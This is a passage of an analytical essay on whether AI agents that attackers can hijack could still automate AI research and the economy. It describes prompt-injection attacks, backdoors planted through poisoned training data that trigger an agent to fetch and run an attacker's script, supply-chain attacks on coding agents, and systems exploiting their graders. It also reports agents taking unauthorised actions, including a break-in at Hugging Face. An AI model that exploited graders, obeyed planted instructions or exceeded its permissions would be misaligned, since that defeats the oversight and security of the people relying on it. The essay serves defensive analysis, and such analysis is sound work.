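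The evidence fits a tradeoff between speed, intelligence and security fairly well. An ordinary agent is fast and smart, but attackers can hijack it. An agent can be smart and secure if a careful person checks every step, but it is then slow. CaMeL runs quickly enough (Foerster and colleagues' version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent) but gives up some of the ability to respond to surprises. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper by 11 researchers who acknowledge this tradeoff. Their designs limit agents in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

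The trilemma is too strong as a law, though, because each of the three qualities comes in degrees and the trade-offs between them are changing. CaMeL reduced the performance of the strongest models less than that of the average model. On one set of 60 computer tasks, Foerster and colleagues raised their system's completion rate within three tries from 18% to 58%, mostly by teaching the planner to anticipate what might go wrong. A planner that can foresee most surprises needs to react to fewer of them. Schneier and Raghavan themselves write that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) also says that CaMeL "seems like an important advance".

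The trilemma applies to a single agent, but a company can combine several kinds of worker. A narrow agent can handle the 950 routine invoices while a clerk handles the other 50. The department is then fast on average, secure and as smart as the clerk. The drive-through with a manager in the back works the same way. How well this arrangement works depends on how many cases are routine and whether the others can wait.

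Paying invoices suits these limits because the steps are the same every time, the company's own records supply the values that matter, and a day's delay on an odd case does little harm. The same goes for issuing refunds, updating customer records and booking travel from approved suppliers. A laboratory can go further and remove many sources by keeping a research system off the internet.

These limits matter most when an agent's next step has to depend on a stranger's text. An agent that repairs a computer by following instructions from an online forum can't plan every step before reading them, and an agent that negotiates with a supplier can't know its next move until the supplier replies. A planner could prepare for a few likely replies, but the more freedom it leaves the agent to handle others, the weaker the guarantee becomes. Human approval doesn't help when the work has to be done quickly,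 as when an agent must shut out an intruder within seconds. For such work, a company has to rely on the model's own resistance to attack, cap the losses, or leave the job to people.

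## Whether exploitable AI could automate AI research

Research agents in an AI laboratory mostly read the laboratory's own code and results, and customers cannot email them. The laboratory can choose who uses them, log everything they do and disconnect them from the internet. It can also rerun an experiment if the result looks wrong.

The subject matter of AI research is also fairly harmless, since experiments can mislead researchers but nobody designs them to do so. Good average-case performance might therefore be enough for research, as it was for the Go players who used KataGo for three years before anyone exploited it.

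But no laboratory writes all of its own software and training data, and a system in training can exploit the laboratory's graders.

### What outsiders can reach

An automated AI researcher would take in roughly the following.

| Input | Who produces it | How an outsider could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own code and results | Staff and agents | By breaking in, or through another input in this table |
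| Software packages | Mostly strangers | Publish a malicious version, or edit the instructions that say what to install |
| Papers and documentation | Mostly strangers | Hide instructions or false claims in the text |
| Web data for training | Strangers | Post poisoned text before the laboratory collects it |
| Other agents' output | The laboratory's agents | Hijack one agent and let it pass the attack on |
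| Scores | The laboratory's graders | Seldom directly, though the agent being scored may exploit them |

So outsiders can influence most of the inputs, but usually only indirectly. Someone who hides an instruction in a paper doesn't know which agent will read it or what that agent can do.

Developers give coding agents some inputs that are easy to overlook, such as "skills", files of reusable instructions that may come from third parties. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) edited skills so that they still seemed to serve their original purpose but made the agent favour a package the attacker controlled. The attack worked during ordinary coding tasks, without changes to the model, its training data or the user's request.

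### Poisoned training data

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

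Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, attacks get easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to plant the same 250 documents. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

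Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, though. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says the result concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that with a backdoor that would matter to a laboratory. They trained small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it when it met the trigger.

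One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
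|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem. The most effective poison was also hard to filter out because it stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, fake transcripts of an agent obeying the rule succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the largest model.

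These results are worrying for a laboratory because its own files can set off the backdoor, and the attacker needs no contact with the agent after planting the text. But poisoning 0.1% of the training data takes a lot of documents, about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the success rate for the rare string in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with a single training run at each level. They didn't test the file-path trigger with so few documents, so it's unclear whether a few hundred could plant anything as useful to an attacker as this command. The upward trend with model size is a bad sign, but frontier models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether it continues that far.

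Some evidence also suggests that later training can remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor almost unchanged, possibly because preference data about harmful requests directly affects a model's refusals but has little to do with which command it types when a certain file path appears.

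Keeping the agent off the internet would defeat this backdoor, since the download would fail. It wouldn't stop a backdoor that made the agent write subtly faulty code. Hu and colleagues consider that case especially concerning, but they tested only a fixed command.

### Software written by strangers

Attacks through software packages are less speculative, because criminals already carry them out. Most programs, including those that train AI, rely on packages that other people publish in public registries. Installing a package can run its code immediately. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes an attack on PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. The attacker published a package under the name of one of PyTorch's internal components, and the package stole access keys from people who ran the normal installation.

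Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents would notice such tricks. They asked each agent to set up a project and hid the attack in the project's ordinary documentation. Agents almost always corrected an obvious misspelling such as "tranformers". They were worse at catching plausible names, such as "azurecore" for the real package "azure-core". When the documentation pointed to an untrusted registry, almost all of them installed from it.

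The result depended on the harness (the software through which a model runs commands) as well as on the model. When the untrusted registry was on the developer's own machine, one model caught the attack in all 10 runs with one harness and in 9 of 30 with another. When the registry was external, the same model caught the attack in none of 10 runs with the first harness and in all 10 with the second. So a laboratory can't judge how exposed it is to such attacks by testing the model alone.

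The agents had much of the knowledge they needed. One installed a misspelled package without comment, but when someone later asked whether it had verified the package, it fully described the checks it had skipped. Warnings in the prompt helped only against the specific danger they mentioned. For example, a prompt about package versions raised detection of versions with known security holes from 2 runs in 10 to all 10. A fixed program that checked each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap.

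Attacks hidden in documentation can also get past defences that stop explicit instructions. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which strong defences blocked every attack written as an explicit instruction, but the same payload succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time when the agent found it in documentation it reused.

In 2026, malicious packages reached OpenAI twice. On 31 March, an attacker added malware to Axios, a library downloaded over 100 million times in a typical week, and an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. That process had access to the certificate that identifies Mac applications as genuine OpenAI software, according to the company's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

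SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reported that attackers compromised more than 170 packages on 11 May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware got onto two employees' devices and stole a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property or altered its software.

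Neither account involves an AI being tricked. In March, the automated process wasn't tied to an exact version of the software it used, and nobody had set a minimum age for new packages. By May, OpenAI was introducing such a minimum but hadn't yet applied it to the two devices. Human researchers already face this risk, and automated ones would too. But an agent may install packages much faster, without anyone looking at their names first.

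Malware on a developer's machine can also misuse the developer's AI tools. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with 4.6 million weekly downloads. The malware checked for three AI coding assistants and used any it found to search for secrets worth stealing.

Some of these attackers have links to states. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), who work in Google's threat intelligence group, attribute the Axios attack to a financially motivated group connected with North Korea. The malware went to anyone who installed the library, so the attack isn't evidence of a campaign against AI research. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that highly capable AI will attract nation-state attackers, which is hard to dispute. The essay suggests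 that states which fear retaliation would mostly stick to espionage, because victims are less likely to notice it. A laboratory would have good reason to fear the theft of its system, but theft wouldn't prevent research automation and might even spread it to whoever stole the system.

### What isolation would cost

A laboratory could keep its research agents off the internet and give them a mirror, an internal copy of the packages, papers and web pages they are likely to need. Storing text is cheap. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, which at about four characters per token is about one terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to let in and keeping the copy up to date.

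One simple rule is a minimum release age, which makes the software that installs packages refuse any version published too recently, in the hope that somebody else will discover any malware first. Larsen and colleagues date the insertion of the Axios malware to a three-hour window, so even a delay of a few days would have given defenders time to find it. The rule also delays useful updates, including security fixes. It would protect less if everybody waited, although automated scanners, like the one that flagged the Nx malware, can examine a package as soon as it appears.

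Waiting costs more when the researcher is fast. Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours and takes an agent two. If the agent needs one package that isn't in the mirror, and approval takes four hours, the project takes six hours. The speed-up falls from 50 to about 17. The laboratory can give the agent other projects in the meantime, so its total output needn't fall much. If the approval takes ten minutes of someone's attention, that is also a small price for 100 hours of work. (These numbers are made up, and a project that needs a new package every few minutes would look much worse.)

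Isolation is more expensive for research that needs to interact with the outside world, such as training agents to use real websites. It also doesn't stop some attacks, because a mirror includes any poisoned data that was in the material when the laboratory copied it. Even so, a laboratory that can afford to train frontier models can probably afford to deal with these problems. Attacks by outsiders would make automated research slower and more expensive, but it's hard to see how they would make it impossible.

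### Errors in the grader

Disconnecting the network doesn't help if the adversary is the system being trained. Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A high score reinforces the behaviour whether the work was good or the grader made a mistake.

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to make a program run faster, and a script times the result. One attempt in 1,000 tampers with the timer and gets an impossibly good score. The script is correct for 99.9% of attempts, which sounds excellent. But in 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one tampers with the timer is

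1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

If the laboratory keeps the attempt with the best score, it will almost certainly keep one that cheated. The grader is nearly perfect on average, but picking the highest score finds the grader's worst case even without an attacker. Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies this to schemes for training AI safely, most of which use "helper" systems to score or check the main one. For each scheme, FAR AI's researchers rated the ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper. They call the ratings subjective.

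| Training scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a grader that has learned from human judgements | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge the work, for instance by debating it) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (imitating a model that can consult copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
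| Auditing the system with an AI tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper when training directly maximises the helper's score. Imitation carries less risk because the system only has to match its examples, but it "maxes out at around human performance", which limits its use for research that people can't already do. An auditing tool doesn't score the system during training, but a laboratory that has spent a fortune on a model won't discard it after one failed audit. It will adjust the training and try again, and after enough rounds it may have selected a model that passes the audit but still has the problems the audit was meant to detect.

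Human graders have the same problem. The essay mentions a training process that learned to fool people by only appearing to grasp an object.

A good reply to this argument is that a grader has to withstand only the optimisation that the laboratory applies to it, whereas the argument assumes that it has to be robust in general. When a system begins to exploit an error, the exploit shows up in its output. People mark that output down, the laboratory retrains the grader on their corrections, and training resumes. On this view, a fragile grader only adds to the cost of training, because it needs more human feedback than a robust one.

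Laboratories can also limit how far the system moves between corrections. Instead of maximising the grader's score alone, they can train it to maximise

E[*r*(*x*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *r*(*x*) is the grader's score for an output *x*, and E is the average over the system's outputs. π is the system in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far apart their output probabilities are. A larger β increases the penalty for drifting from the starting point. This penalty keeps the system near the kinds of output on which the grader is most reliable. Without such a penalty, according to the FAR AI essay, systems find gibberish that graders score highly.

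The reply fits experience with chatbots. Developers have trained them on human feedback for years, and they work well enough to sell even though none of the graders used to train them is robust against a determined attacker.

Whether it also holds for automated researchers depends on how much the grader learns from each correction. If the grader can generalize from a few examples, it will need few corrections. If it has to learn every exploit separately, it could need an enormous number. KataGo is a discouraging precedent, since it trained on many examples of one attack and still lost to variations. But KataGo's attackers could practise against a frozen copy indefinitely, while a laboratory can stop the search at any time to retrain the grader.

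Somebody must also recognise the exploit. Gibberish is easy to recognise as a bad answer, but it is much harder to tell when a new training method has done well on small tests for reasons that won't hold in a larger model, and harder still if the system is better at the subject than the staff are. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is also less useful here, because a system meant to discover things that model couldn't has to move far from it, toward kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training.

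Exploited graders also make it hard to measure how far automation has come. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider these figures robust. The higher figure is at least four and a half doublings above the lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that time horizons double roughly every four months, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A research manager deciding which projects to hand over could reach very different conclusions depending on which figure they used.

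### What exploitable systems already do

Laboratories already use AI systems that aren't robust to do AI research. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure.

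OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

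Both companies were measuring themselves, and both benefit from appearing far ahead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But nobody was attacking these agents, so making them harder to hijack wouldn't have helped.

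In August and September 2026, Axios and the Associated Press reported training pauses at OpenAI. The pauses followed unauthorised conduct by the company's own agents, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and were not caused by outsiders hijacking its systems.

In the practical sense of "requires", then, AI research doesn't seem to require adversarial robustness against outsiders. Laboratories already choose to give a large share of the work to models that outsiders can still sometimes hijack. But this falls short of research automation, and the figures come from laboratories where people check what the agents do, so they don't show how well this would work with much less checking.

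How much checking a laboratory can drop depends on how good its graders are. A program can test whether code runs, or whether a model predicts text that the agent has never seen, and an agent that can't access the test has little opportunity to cheat. Much of this work can be automated. Choosing a question worth asking, or deciding whether a result means what the agent claims, still takes judgement, and that is roughly where Kirgis and colleagues' agents fell short. If people still have to do a fifth of the original work, the formula from the invoice example limits the overall speed-up to a factor of five, however fast the agents become. Better graders would raise that limit even if the agents remained as easy to hijack as they are now.

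## Whether exploitable AI could automate the wider economy

A laboratory can keep most strangers away from its research agents, but a business needs customers and suppliers, some of whom will lie. How much this matters depends on the work.

### Which work strangers can reach

| Work | Example | What an outsider can influence | What a successful attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-office calculation | Forecasting how much stock each shop needs | Almost nothing, except by buying things | Almost nothing |
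| Email | Sorting a manager's inbox and drafting replies | The full text of any incoming message | Private documents, or a message in the manager's name |
| Purchasing | Comparing suppliers and placing orders | Product descriptions, prices and reviews | A sale the buyer should have refused |
| Lending | Approving small-business loans | The application and supporting documents | The loan |
| Negotiation | Agreeing a price for a used van | Everything the other side writes | Better terms |
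| Security | Deciding whether a program is malware | The program itself | Access to the network |

Email is the easiest of these to attack, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. Lending attracts fewer attempts, but each success is worth more to the attacker. Security work exists only because people try to attack systems.

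Most jobs mix tasks that are exposed to manipulation with safe ones. A bank could automate a loan officer's repayment calculations, for example, and leave a person to check whether applicants' documents are genuine. The share of tasks that are exposed is therefore smaller than the share of jobs that include an exposed task. Economists estimating which jobs AI could do generally don't consider who supplies the inputs, so there is no good figure for either share.

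### The case that few attackers will come

An exposed task is dangerous only if someone attacks it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that for most companies nobody will, or that an attacker will have an easier option. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter a scan so that a classifier misreads it, but altering the medical record would take much less effort. Malware writers can already get past antivirus software with standard tools that disguise a program, without knowing anything about machine learning.

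Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer errors only when

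*z* < *Ap*

If a company's model is 95% accurate and one in 100 inputs is an attack, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. This leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

Errors rarely cost the same, as they acknowledge. An honest borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court can make them. A fraudster moves the money abroad. If an attack costs *c*ₐ and an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ, the condition becomes

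*c*ₐ / *c*ₙ > (1 − *p*)*z* / (*p*(*A* − *z*))

Suppose one loan application in 1,000 is an attack and making the model robust lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. The robust model is then worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than 55 times as much as an ordinary mistake. That is possible in lending but hard to imagine for stock forecasts.

Even where attacks are likely, Raff and colleagues usually prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring customers to register with a credit card, checking a random sample of decisions and retraining the model often enough that old attacks stop working. Antivirus software is an exception because anyone can install it at home and study it for as long as they like, which leaves the vendor few alternatives to a more robust model. Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and found that most involved researchers,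 not criminals.

Driverless taxis support the view that AI can be widely used even if it is exploitable. Researchers showed years ago that a few stickers could make a vision system misread a stop sign. But by the spring of 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and altered signs don't seem to have caused it serious trouble. Activists who wanted to stop driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 put traffic cones on the hoods instead of altering signs.

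But a taxi is an unusually poor target. An attacker has to go to a particular street to make one misread a sign, and earns nothing by it. An attacker in another country can email thousands of agents at once, and some of those agents can send money. Raff and colleagues were also writing before companies gave language models access to inboxes and payment tools. They rated training-data poisoning as unrealistic two years before Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

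A low rate of attacks today is also weak evidence about the future. Companies will probably fix only the weaknesses that are worth an attacker's time and leave the rest, along with any they don't know about. These unfixed weaknesses accumulate as companies automate more work. They do little harm until the sums at stake rise or better tools make attacks cheaper, and then many may become profitable to exploit at about the same time. A bank would probably cope, since it has always had to deal with thieves, but a chain of dental clinics with an automated front desk might not.

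### What attackers were doing in 2026

Two searches of the public web suggest that serious attacks on agents were still rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

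Few of these injections were attempts at theft. In about 80% of cases the site's operator wrote the injection, often to annoy or detect programs that copy the site's content. The most common one tells an AI to return random numbers. Others tell it to praise a product, give only positive reviews or recommend a job applicant. Even after adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract secrets or private instructions, on ten pages.

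The injections also worked poorly. The researchers tested them on 13 models asked to summarise a page. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which makes it clearer that an instruction sits in a comment or a hidden field.

Google did a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It too found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a page that feeds them endless text. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and one was clearly an experiment. Some pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February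 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, though from a low base.

Both searches were for well-known phrases, so they would miss the best attacks, such as the email about a restructuring that fooled ChatGPT. The archive also contains no private email and little social media. So these results are good evidence that crude attacks on public pages are rare, but they provide little evidence about what arrives in a company's inbox.

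Google expects attacks on AI systems to become more frequent and more sophisticated. Until recently, a hijacked system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably, which limited what an attacker could gain. More capable agents are better targets, and attackers are using their own agents to make attacks cheaper. Google sells security products and so has some interest in saying this, but the reasoning seems sound.

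### A break-even rule

A company comes out ahead by automating a task when

*v* > *f* × *q* × *L*

where *v* is the value of automating the task once, *f* is the number of attacks per task, *q* is the share of attacks that succeed and *L* is the loss from a successful one.

Suppose a company gains $2 from each task it automates with an AI agent, 2% of attacks on the agent succeed, and each successful attack costs the company $5,000. With one attack per 1,000 tasks, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.02 × $5,000, or $0.10 per task, so automation is worthwhile. If attacks rise to one per 20 tasks, the expected loss is $5 per task and the company is better off using human workers. The break-even point is one attack per 50 tasks.

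The rate on public web pages is far below that. If an agent reads ten random pages per task, it encounters an injection about once in 12,400 tasks, and the expected loss per task is less than a cent. This estimate is too high because it treats every injection, including pranks, as an attempt to steal $5,000. But attackers don't choose pages at random, so an agent that shops for expensive electronics will probably encounter more injections.

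The clerk makes mistakes too. If the same attacks would fool the clerk 1% of the time, and each success would cost the company the same amount, automation adds only one percentage point to the attacks' success rate, and the company can tolerate one attack per 25 tasks instead of one per 50. The rule relies on an average, though, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one email fools every copy of an agent on the same day. A company that couldn't survive such a day needs a wider margin than the rule gives.

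The rule also counts only the company's own losses. If a hijacked shopping agent wastes customers' money and the company doesn't have to refund them, *L* is small for the company, so it will deploy an agent that does more harm than good. Liability law therefore affects how much exposed work companies automate, as well as who pays for the damage.

An individual company can treat the attack rate as fixed, but for the economy as a whole it depends on how many companies use agents. Suppose it costs a criminal $50,000 to develop an attack on a popular model, the attack works on 2% of agents, and each success earns $500. (The victim can easily lose much more than the criminal gains.) With 1,000 agents to attack, the criminal expects to earn $10,000 and doesn't bother. With 10,000 agents, the expected earnings are $100,000 and the attack is profitable. In general, attacking pays when the number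 of agents *N* exceeds

*C* / (*q* × *g*)

where *C* is the cost of developing the attack and *g* is the gain per success. With these invented numbers the threshold is 5,000 agents. Early adopters may have a quiet few years and conclude that their agents are safe. The companies that follow them make attacks worthwhile, and the early adopters then suffer those attacks too.

If the attack rate rises from one per 1,000 tasks to one per 20, companies will withdraw agents from tasks worth less than $5. There will then be fewer targets, so some attackers will give up. Adoption could settle at a level where agents are barely worth using in the most exposed work, while companies continue to automate everything else.

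Better defences that reduce the success rate of attacks from 2% to 0.2% raise the tolerable attack rate from one per 50 tasks to one per five. They also raise the number of agents a criminal needs to target from 5,000 to 50,000. A developer can spread the cost of these defences over all its customers, just as the criminal spreads the cost of an attack over all the victims. Whether growth in the use of agents favours attackers or defenders depends on whether the cost per victim or the cost per customer falls faster.

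### Agents that trade with strangers

A few experiments have let AI agents do business with people or programs that try to take advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a version of Claude, called Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase. Staff talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and Anthropic reports that it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

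For the second phase, the researchers used newer models, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius then rarely had a losing week and got much better at dealing with honest customers, but it remained easy to fool. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the shop's AI manager, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

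The AI manager was meant to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the manager and the shopkeeper sharing the same underlying model. A second agent can't supervise the first well if the same stories persuade both.

Project Vend shows that a business can become more profitable while its agent is still gullible. But the stakes were low, a person had to approve purchases, and the customers were colleagues who were mostly amusing themselves. The researchers also added no new defences against manipulation, so the shop isn't a fair test of how well a careful company could do.

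In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that offered certain items and services, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of their offers. Some businesses tried to cheat by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at their competitors, or planting false system instructions in their descriptions.

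Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the attempts to manipulate it. Against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, planted instructions often captured every payment, and ordinary sales tricks also worked on the two smaller ones. But all the models tended to take the first offer they received, so resisting manipulation did not make the better ones ready to trade with strangers. The models chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A dishonest business could exploit this by quickly offering a bad price, without making any false claims.

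When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, the value customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They didn't test whether businesses could exploit this deliberately, but sellers have long flooded markets with near-identical listings.

These results come from invented restaurants, and the models are now old. The cheating businesses also used fixed scripts and couldn't learn from their failures, whereas the staff who teased Claudius could keep talking until something worked. That may explain why Sonnet 4.5 did so well in the simulation even though it ran Claudius for part of the second phase.

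In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who gave instructions beforehand and couldn't intervene. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people generally rated the deals as fair. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, twice with a mix of a strong and a weak model. Among items that sold in at least two of the four runs, the strong model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did.

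Nobody hacked anything in Project Deal, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially adversarial. But the result matters for the break-even rule, because a company can't count losses it doesn't notice. A purchasing agent that overpays by a fifth on every order could cost more than one that suffers an occasional theft, and it might stay in use for years.

### Adoption so far

Companies are adopting AI without waiting for it to become robust. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion,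 about 0.2% of US output.

These figures show that many customers find exploitable AI worth paying for, but not that it is doing exposed work unsupervised, because none of them distinguishes an agent that writes code from one that approves loans. They also don't show much about output. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This level of adoption is consistent with AI taking over most paid work, but also with AI remaining a popular tool for people who check its work.

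Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect the second for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the economic effect of AI depends on how fast people and organisations change, which happens much more slowly than models improve. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Counting users also exaggerates how much a technology has spread. In 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

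They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, even though no attacker was involved. If they are right, making AI robust would remove only one of several obstacles, and companies would still need years to learn where they could rely on it. They also expect people to spend more and more of their work specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

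The comparison with electricity may understate how fast AI can spread. A company can start using a new model within minutes, and a new firm built around agents has no old production line to replace. But a new firm that wants to lend money still needs a licence, a record of losses and someone answerable when a loan goes wrong. Slow adoption would give developers more time to improve their defences before agents handle large sums. Exploitability would then delay the transformation only in work where defences improve more slowly than organisations adapt.

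### How much work could stay human

Suppose companies automate everything except the tasks where attacks would cost them too much. Whether the result is transformative depends on how much the remaining human work holds back the rest of the economy.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, provide a way to work this out. They treat the economy's output as a combination of many tasks. If *x*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, total output is

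*Y* = [∫ *x*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*]^(σ/(σ−1))

with the integral taken over all tasks, from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, it can't do so very well. A bank that gets a hundred times as much bookkeeping done doesn't need fewer loan decisions.

If σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to *Y* = 1/∫(1/*x*ᵢ)d*i*. Before automation, workers are spread evenly across tasks, every *x*ᵢ is 1 and output is 1. Suppose AI then does 80% of the tasks so cheaply that their quantity is practically unlimited. Those tasks add almost nothing to the integral, because 1/*x*ᵢ is close to zero. All the workers move to the remaining 20% of tasks, each of which gets five times as much labour. The integral is then about 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04, so output is about 25.

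For any share *s* of tasks that stays human, the same steps give a maximum of

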